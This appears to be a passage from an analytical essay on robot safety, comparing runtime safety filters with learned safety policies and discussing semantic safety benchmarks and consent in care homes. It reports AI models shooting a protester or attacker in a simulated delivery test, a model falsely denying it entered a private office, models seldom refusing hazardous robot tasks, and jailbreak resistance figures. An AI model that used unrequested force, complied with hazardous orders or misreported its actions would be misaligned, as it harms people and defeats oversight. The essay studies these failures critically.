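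Yang and colleagues prove that the filter works in a simulation that advances in small time steps, provided the body follows commands exactly. With steps of 0.005 seconds and an α of 2, the gap can shrink by at most 1% per step, apart from an error that becomes negligible as the steps get shorter. The proof covers movements that satisfy the filter's condition, but it doesn't show that a trained policy will satisfy that condition by itself.

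To find out whether it does, the researchers trained four versions of the agent on the flat area with obstacles and tested some of them both with and without the filter.

| Training | Filter still running in the test? | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor safety term | No | 51.4% |
| Filter only | No | 38.7% |
| Filter only | Yes | 98.8% |
| Safety term only | No | 91.9% |
| Both | No | 92.7% |
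| Both | Yes | 99.0% |

When the filter was removed, the agent that had trained with only the filter did worse than an agent with no safety training, probably because it had come to rely on the filter's corrections. With the filter in place, the same agent did almost as well as the best agent in the table, which supports the earlier point that a robot should train under the same restrictions it will work under.

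Among the agents that ran unfiltered, the safety term seems to have produced nearly all the improvement. Adding the filter to training raised success from 91.9% to 92.7%, a difference of eight environments in a thousand that could easily be chance. The filter made more difference when Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the agent's motion. Success was then 91.7% for training with both the safety term and the filter, and 87.6% for training with the safety term alone. The filter also prevented violations during training, which would be very important for a robot that learned among people, though it matters little in a simulator.

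They then trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot and ran it without the filter, partly because noisy estimates of the robot's position make a filter unreliable on real hardware. The robot located obstacles with a depth camera and avoided them even when its commands directed it into one. For stairs, *h* measured the distance between the swinging foot and the next riser, so that the robot would not catch its toe. It climbed stairs with 0.3-metre risers, where a policy without the safety training stumbled. These were individual demonstrations, and the success rates in the table come only from the simulated agent.

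### Whether an absorbed limit is still a limit

Yang and colleagues say that their policy "internalizes" safety, but without the filter the agent fails in 7.3% of environments, up from 1.0% with it. The trained policy only tends to avoid unsafe movements, whereas a limit on the permitted set would exclude them every time.

The policy also contains no list of forbidden movements. An engineer can read the rule in the filter but must run tests to learn whether the policy follows it. The G1 can respond to an obstacle it has never seen because its camera supplies the obstacle's position, and a care robot could respond to a consent variable in its state in much the same way. But changing the rule itself would require training the policy further. If the home decided that robots must keep twice as far from people with walking frames, an operator could edit a filter that afternoon. A filter can also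 log every movement it corrects.

A defender could reply that good conduct in people works in much the same way, since a nurse who would never think of walking in uninvited is more dependable than one who has to be stopped at the door. The reply has some merit, because a robot that seldom proposes forbidden movements is safer if its filter fails, and the table shows how badly an agent can behave when it has learned to rely on one. But a nurse with good habits can also state the rule and notice that a new case falls under it, and nothing in these experiments suggests that the G1's policy can do either. Training gives the policy a habit of compliance, while the limit itself is still the rule that the designer wrote. If that rule matters, it best belongs in a filter that keeps running after the policy has learned to satisfy it.

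### Robots that take instructions in words

Many newer robots run on vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into movements. A designer cannot write a separate reward for every instruction a user might give, so the limits have to hold across tasks.

SafeVLA (2025) builds constraints into the reinforcement learning that fine-tunes a vision-language-action model. Tayal and Nambi (2026) say in *ShieldVLA* that current methods mostly enforce these constraints with a multiplier, which turns them into soft penalties on the expected total cost, weighed against reward. The robot then either keeps violating some constraints or becomes too cautious. *VLSA* (2025) similarly says that reinforcement learning on its own typically treats safety as a soft objective.

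Tayal and Nambi propose to stop trading reward against cost at every step. They train a second network, a "safety critic", to identify the states from which a robot can still avoid danger. In those states, training improves the robot's performance on the task, while near unsafe states it concentrates on recovery. This resembles a lexicographic order. Unlike a plain list of forbidden actions, it also gives the robot something to do when it is already in danger. Across five tests of navigation and handling objects, the method had 57% less safety cost than SafeVLA on average, and its success rate was 0.13 higher on a scale from 0 to 1.

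Improvement on both measures suggests that SafeVLA's trade-off was reducing both the robot's safety and its performance. But 43% of the safety cost remained. That may be good progress on scraped furniture, but a robot that entered bedrooms uninvited 57% less often would still be breaking a rule against doing so.

Other researchers address safety at different stages. *SafeDojo* (2026) argues that many constrained methods explore unsafely while they learn, so it trains the robot partly on imagined video. A model predicts what the camera would see after each action and how unsafe the result would be. *VLSA* leaves the trained model unchanged and adds a layer that enforces explicit constraints as the robot moves, which avoids the expense of retraining. Of these methods, *VLSA* comes closest to settling what is allowed before the robot acts.

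### Written rules and the tests for them

A barrier function can keep a gripper away from a person, but it can't detect whether the gripper is holding a bottle of water or bleach. Recognising that kind of hazard is part of what engineers call semantic safety. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others may cover. Google DeepMind's (2026) model card for the version of Gemini Robotics that runs on the robot itself similarly recommends a reasoning model for semantic safety, low-level controllers for collisions, balance and force, and safety mechanisms in the hardware.

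The rules for the semantic layer can be written in plain English. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) tests such rules with the ASIMOV benchmark. Each question describes a situation, sometimes with an image, and gives an instruction. The model labels the instruction as desirable or undesirable, with or without a written set of rules called a "constitution", and the researchers compare its answers with human judgements. They also study whether automatic amendments improve a constitution, and how specific its rules should be.

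Knoks and Slavkovik would call "desirable" an evaluative word and "permitted" a deontic one, so an action could pass the test without being permitted. Bringing a resident her medicine quickly may look desirable even when she has told the robot to stay out.

The test materials include Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which have the same gap. In order of priority, a robot must not injure people or let them come to harm, must obey human orders unless that would break the first law, and must protect itself unless that would break either of the others. None of the laws mentions property, privacy or consent. If a visitor orders the robot into somebody else's bedroom and nobody will come to harm, the second law requires it to go in.

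*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces ASIMOV-Agentic, a newer Google DeepMind test of whether a reasoning model refuses unsafe requests to use its tools, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when unsure. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the company's reasoning model released in July beat its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. The model stopped a humanoid robot when a person came close and resumed work only once the area was clear.

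The most recent figures concern jailbreaks, instructions that disguise an unsafe request as a routine task. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them and Gemini Robotics ER 2 resisted 82%. That is a drop in the failure rate from about one in six to one in 200. Google DeepMind released a public test called ASIMOV-Jailbreak on the same day in November, but did not say the 99.5% was a score on that test.

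Tests outside the company have gone less well. In September, the group Robocurve had three AI models control real two-armed robots and asked them to do five hazardous tasks. Popular AI (2026) reports in *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* that the models explicitly refused in 22 of 300 trials, and that 20 of those refusals came from one model refusing one task. If Robocurve divided the trials evenly, that model refused that task every time, and the other 280 trials produced only two refusals. Popular AI concludes that a model's refusals are a weak safeguard and that the robot itself needs limits.

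In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) put five models in charge of a simulated delivery robot to test whether they would use force that nobody had asked for. When a protester blocked the warehouse entrance, GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs and then carried on with the delivery. In another scene, a man was beating a warehouse worker, and Gemini 4 Neon shot the attacker in 20 of 30 runs. The other three models never shot anyone.

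The protester, like the linen trolley, is an obstacle between the robot and its reward, and no ordinary exception would permit the shooting. The attacker is a harder case because many legal systems permit force in defence of another person, within limits, though it is doubtful whether that permission extends to a robot. Counting shots can't settle which of them were breaches, because somebody has to decide first what the norm allows.

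### From collisions to consent

Nearly all of these limits concern physical harm. The safety tests for Google DeepMind's on-device model measured collision rates, movement quality and behaviour in unfamiliar conditions. *AGENTSAFE*, a set of 1,350 hazardous tasks for robots in simulation, covers risks to humans, to the environment and to the robot itself. None of these categories easily covers a robot that gives one resident's photograph album, undamaged, to another resident.

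Much of the difference comes from what a robot's sensors can detect. A depth camera can measure the gap to an obstacle, and a collision produces a force that the robot can detect. But if a resident gave or refused consent an hour earlier, a video of the robot entering may look the same in either case. This is a problem for Tayal and Nambi's method of labelling training data, in which a model that interprets images scores each scene against a written safety rubric, because the scene doesn't show whether the resident consented. A test for nearby people has the same limitation, because the resident may be a metre away whether she invited the robot in or told it to keep out.

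Simulators are also less useful for teaching consent than for teaching physical limits. A physics engine can run thousands of environments at once and detect whether the simulated robot has hit a wall in each. To train a robot on consent, the designer would need to simulate residents who agree, refuse, hesitate and change their minds, and decide in each case whether the answer was valid. If real residents hesitate in ways that the simulated ones don't, the robot will have learned the wrong rule, and its sensors won't detect the error.

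Some of the physical methods could still be adapted. Yang and colleagues used barrier functions only for obstacles and stairs, but a designer could also put a virtual wall across a bedroom door and remove it only while the register recorded the resident's consent. If she withdrew her consent while the robot was 2 metres inside, *h* would drop to −2. With an α of 0.25, the filter would require the robot to move towards the door at half a metre per second or faster. This required speed falls as the robot gets closer to the wall, so the designer would have to place the wall slightly outside the door to be sure that the robot left the room. The filter would handle movement well, including the duty to leave, but it would depend entirely on the register for whether the resident had consented.

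A few robots have learned norms about what is allowed. Baxter learned who owned the objects on a table, Pepper asked which actions were allowed in which rooms, and Scheutz and Little's simulated shopper learned not to shoplift. Each system recorded or inferred what was allowed and kept it separate from the task. None of them had to judge whether someone's consent was valid, such as a nod from a frail person.

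Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, came closer to testing the bedroom rule. They put five Claude models in six everyday situations, first asking what each model would do and then giving it control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always said they would behave well, but when controlling the robot they often misunderstood their surroundings and behaved much worse. In 62 of 100 runs of a scenario involving a private office, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered the office, although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so this figure doesn't show how often such denials would happen in everyday use. It also measures false denials of a breach rather than breaches themselves.

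The gap between the two halves of the experiment suggests that written rules alone are not enough to settle permission, because a model can answer correctly about private offices and still fail to recognise that it has driven into one. The denials also matter for auditing. A manager might ask the robot whether it has been in a resident's room, but a door sensor would be more reliable.
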